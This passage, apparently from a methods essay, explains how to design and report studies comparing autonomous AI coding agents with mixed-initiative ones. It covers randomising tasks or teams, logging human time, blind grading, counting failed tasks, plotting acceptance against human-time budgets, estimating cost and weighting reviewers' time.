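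But the pilot's 1.8 doesn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working alone. If Opus 4.6 had a time savings factor of 2, Fable 5's would be about 3.6. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down, with a factor of 0.8, Fable 5's would be only about 1.4. Multiplying the factors is safe only when both come from similar people doing similar work.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes filling the gap by estimating how long a set task would take without AI, for example 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then timing someone doing it with the latest agent. This is practical, but the resulting uplift factor is only as accurate as the estimate of the time without AI.

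METR's design would also work for comparing an autonomous system with a mixed-initiative one. Researchers would keep the model the same and randomly vary how people work with it. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, recommend a similar comparison to test whether adding a second agent to criticise the work improves research. The versions with and without the critic should use the same model and a comparable computing budget, which should include the critic's consumption. Otherwise a better result might come from the extra computation. Their framework is conceptual and untested, but the advice applies directly here because an autonomous system often uses computing power to check itself where a mixed-initiative one would ask its user.

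### Choosing the standard, the tasks and the people

Researchers have to set the standard for acceptable work before they see the results, because it can determine which system wins. According to METR's *Notes*, a page of its less polished research updates, software maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. For example, an autonomous system might pass the tests on 80 of 100 tasks and a mixed-initiative system on 70, while maintainers would accept the work on 40 and 55 respectively. A researcher who chose the standard after seeing these numbers could choose the winner. For the discount-code bug, a suitable standard might be that valid codes work, existing tests still pass, and a maintainer who doesn't know how the fix was made would merge it.

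Researchers should then draw tasks at random from a list that wasn't made for the study, such as a team's backlog of open issues, before anyone knows which system will handle which task. This prevents the selection effects that arose when METR's developers chose which tasks to submit. The sample will include some open issues that nobody would have fixed, so it helps to ask the team beforehand which tasks it intends to do and to report the results for those separately.

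The participants should resemble the people who will use the system. One expert told Paskov and colleagues about recruiting law students for a study of legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Students may need more time to check a contract, which would make a system that relies on checking look worse than it would in a law firm.

Participants' experience with AI also matters, and chance can distribute it unevenly in a small study. If 6 of 20 participants are heavy users of agents and the 20 are randomly split into two equal groups, at least five of the six will land in the same group about one time in seven. Experts recommend grouping people by experience first, then randomising within each level. Some also trained beginners, which counts as set-up time.

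The model can change during a study. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. The best solution is to use one fixed version for the whole study, but this needs the provider's cooperation. Without it, researchers can at least run both conditions in the same weeks, so that an update affects them equally. The comparison between the two ways of using the product is then still fair, even though the product changes during the study.

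### Timing and grading the work

Everyone who contributes to the result, including colleagues who review the work, should log their active time on each task. Developers in METR's second trial found this hard when they did other work while an agent ran. A timer that people switch whenever they change tasks would rely less on memory, and screen recordings of a random sample of sessions could show how accurately they use it.

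Some participants will break the rules, for example by steering the autonomous system when they see it going wrong. Paskov and colleagues' experts suggest an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to violations without penalty. Removing all the affected tasks would be risky, because people intervene mostly when the agent is failing, so the autonomous system would keep only its easier cases. The main analysis should keep every task in its assigned group, and a second analysis should exclude the tasks with violations.

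The comparison should include failed and abandoned tasks, because leaving them out can change which system appears to need less human time. Suppose each system gets ten tasks. With the autonomous system, six succeed after 20 minutes of human time each, and people abandon the other four after 50 minutes each. With the mixed-initiative system, nine succeed after 40 minutes each, and people abandon one after 60 minutes. Among successful tasks, the autonomous system takes half as much human time per task. But dividing the total minutes across all ten tasks by the number of accepted results gives about 53 minutes per accepted result for the autonomous system and 47 for the mixed-initiative one.

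Whether to count failed attempts also affects measurements of people working alone. METR's time horizons use the average time of successful human attempts. When ErnestScribbler also accounted for failed attempts, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

Graders don't need to know which system produced the work, even though users will know which one they have. Paskov and colleagues' experts described blinding graders as a partial remedy because it doesn't address users' expectations. To hide the system from graders, researchers would have to remove agent signatures and chat logs from the work and put change descriptions into a common format. They could then ask graders to guess which system produced each result. If the guesses are right much more than half the time in a two-way comparison, the work still contains clues, and the grades may reflect opinions about AI.

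Grading a change when it is merged misses errors that appear later. Evaluators would need to follow each change for a set period, such as 90 days from the merge, and record the time anyone spends repairing or undoing it and handling user complaints. The period needs to be the same for every task because older changes have had more time to fail. Someone also has to trace each repair back to the change that made it necessary, since a team that has moved on may not notice the connection.

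### Randomising tasks, people or teams

| What researchers randomise | Main advantage | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Each person uses both systems, so differences in skill largely cancel out. | People may abandon tasks in the condition they dislike, and what they learn on one task can help with the next. |
| People | Each person can settle into one way of working, including running several agents at once. | The study needs more people, and some will use the other system anyway. |
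| Teams | The result includes effects on reviewers and other colleagues. | There are usually few teams, and they differ in many ways. |

Becker and colleagues randomised tasks in METR's early 2025 trial, which allowed them to get a usable result from only 16 developers. METR notes that randomising developers instead would make it harder to detect an effect. A developer who is naturally twice as fast as the others would count entirely for one side.

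Anthropic randomised people in its trial with social scientists, and many in the control group also used AI. Between March and October 2026, the share of surveyed quantitative social scientists who regularly used coding agents rose from 20% to 40%. A control group's AI use can change a great deal over a six-month study, even if everyone follows the rules.

Randomising teams avoids much of the mixing between colleagues, but members of a team resemble each other, so each additional member adds less information. A standard formula gives the number of independent people that a study is worth:

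effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of people, *m* is the size of each team, and *r* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. With 20 teams of 10 people and an *r* of 0.2, the 200 participants provide about as much information as 71 independent participants. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts suggested a cheaper source of such data. Companies often introduce a tool in stages anyway, and if they randomized the order, the teams still waiting could serve as the control group.

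Randomising tasks is usually the best starting point for comparing an autonomous system with a mixed-initiative one. Both conditions include AI, so people have less reason to withhold tasks or drop out, and reviewers can log their time on each task. Randomising teams is worthwhile when studying effects that can't be seen in a single task, such as whether the review queue grows once everyone hands work over.

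### Plotting success against human time

The following results are from an invented study in which researchers give people either 10 or 60 minutes of active time per task, including review, and count how many outputs meet the standard.

| Human time per task | Autonomous | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 50% accepted | 35% accepted |
| 60 min | 60% accepted | 85% accepted |

An autonomous system can do a fair amount with a short instruction, but extra human time is useful mainly for checking. After 10 minutes, a mixed-initiative system may still be asking questions, while an hour gives the user time to answer them and correct its course. Joining the points with straight lines gives this plot, rounded to the nearest 5%:

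```
Accepted
  85% |                              M
  80% |
  75% |                         M
  70% |
  65% |                    M
  60% |                         A    A
  55% |               *    A
  50% |     A    A
  45% |          M
  40% |
  35% |     M
      +--------------------------------
           10   20   30   40   50   60
             Human minutes per task

A = autonomous   M = mixed-initiative   * = both
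```

The lines cross at about 29 minutes, with the autonomous system getting more tasks accepted below that budget and the mixed-initiative system getting more accepted above it. The winner in a study that tested only one budget would have depended on which budget it used.

The real curves may not be straight, and two points per system aren't enough to locate where they cross. If the mixed-initiative system made most of its progress in the first 20 minutes, the curves would cross much earlier. Researchers could test more budgets or save the work at intervals during a single long session. Saving the work at intervals requires fewer sessions, but someone who expects to have an hour will work differently in the first 10 minutes from someone who has only 10.

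Which system is better also depends on what happens to failed tasks. If a person has to redo each one by hand in *H* minutes, the average human time is 10 + 0.5 × *H* for a 10-minute autonomous attempt and 60 + 0.15 × *H* for a 60-minute mixed-initiative attempt. These are equal when *H* is about 143 minutes. The autonomous system takes less human time on average if the task is quicker than that by hand, and the mixed-initiative system takes less if it is longer.

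Differences between such curves can easily be due to chance. If each percentage is based on 100 tasks, the autonomous system's 15-point lead at 10 minutes has a 95% interval of about 1 to 29 points. With 40 tasks, the interval is about −6 to 36 points, so the mixed-initiative system might actually be ahead.

A large company can afford such a study. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000 per new model, or $200 an hour, and up to ten times as much with experts in fields such as AI research. At $200 an hour, 100 tasks for each of the four percentages would take 233 hours and cost about $47,000, before paying the graders. The post also recommends having two or three engineers try each task, which would multiply the cost but show how much the result depends on the person.

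### What to report

Zheng and colleagues group the measures for a system into the value of the results, the computing cost, and people's effort and experience. They deliberately set no universal weighting among the three. A report that lets readers apply their own would include:

- Active and elapsed time for each system, with active time split by role and by stage of the work.
- The spread as well as the average. Two systems can both average 30 minutes per task, although one always takes about half an hour and the other takes 10 minutes nine times and three and a half hours the tenth.
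- Users' experience, meaning their skill with AI and their familiarity with the work, along with how demanding they found it on a standard workload questionnaire.
- Computing cost, including failed runs and any agents that check the work.
- Repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 92% of the time, but someone or something has to recognise which one.
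- Hidden correction, such as a researcher quietly fixing a broken file before grading, or a colleague repairing the work a month later.
- The main result under other weightings of effort.

A confidence interval from a single trial doesn't account for all the ways a repeat trial might differ. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalysed METR's early-2025 trial, assuming that effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. In repeated trials, the change in working time could then plausibly range from a 55% cut to a 193% increase, a much wider range than METR's own interval. This result depends heavily on that assumption, but it is a good reason to publish results for each person and task, so that others can combine them with later studies.

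The weight given to each person's time can change the ranking even when the measurements are exact. Suppose a handed-over task takes 20 minutes of a developer's time and 30 of a senior reviewer's, while a shared session takes 45 and 15. If every minute counts the same, handing over is better, at 50 minutes against 60. If a reviewer's minute counts three times as much, the totals become 110 and 90, and the shared session is better. The ranking changes when a reviewer's minute counts about 1.7 times as much as a developer's, and publishing that threshold lets each company decide which ranking applies to it.
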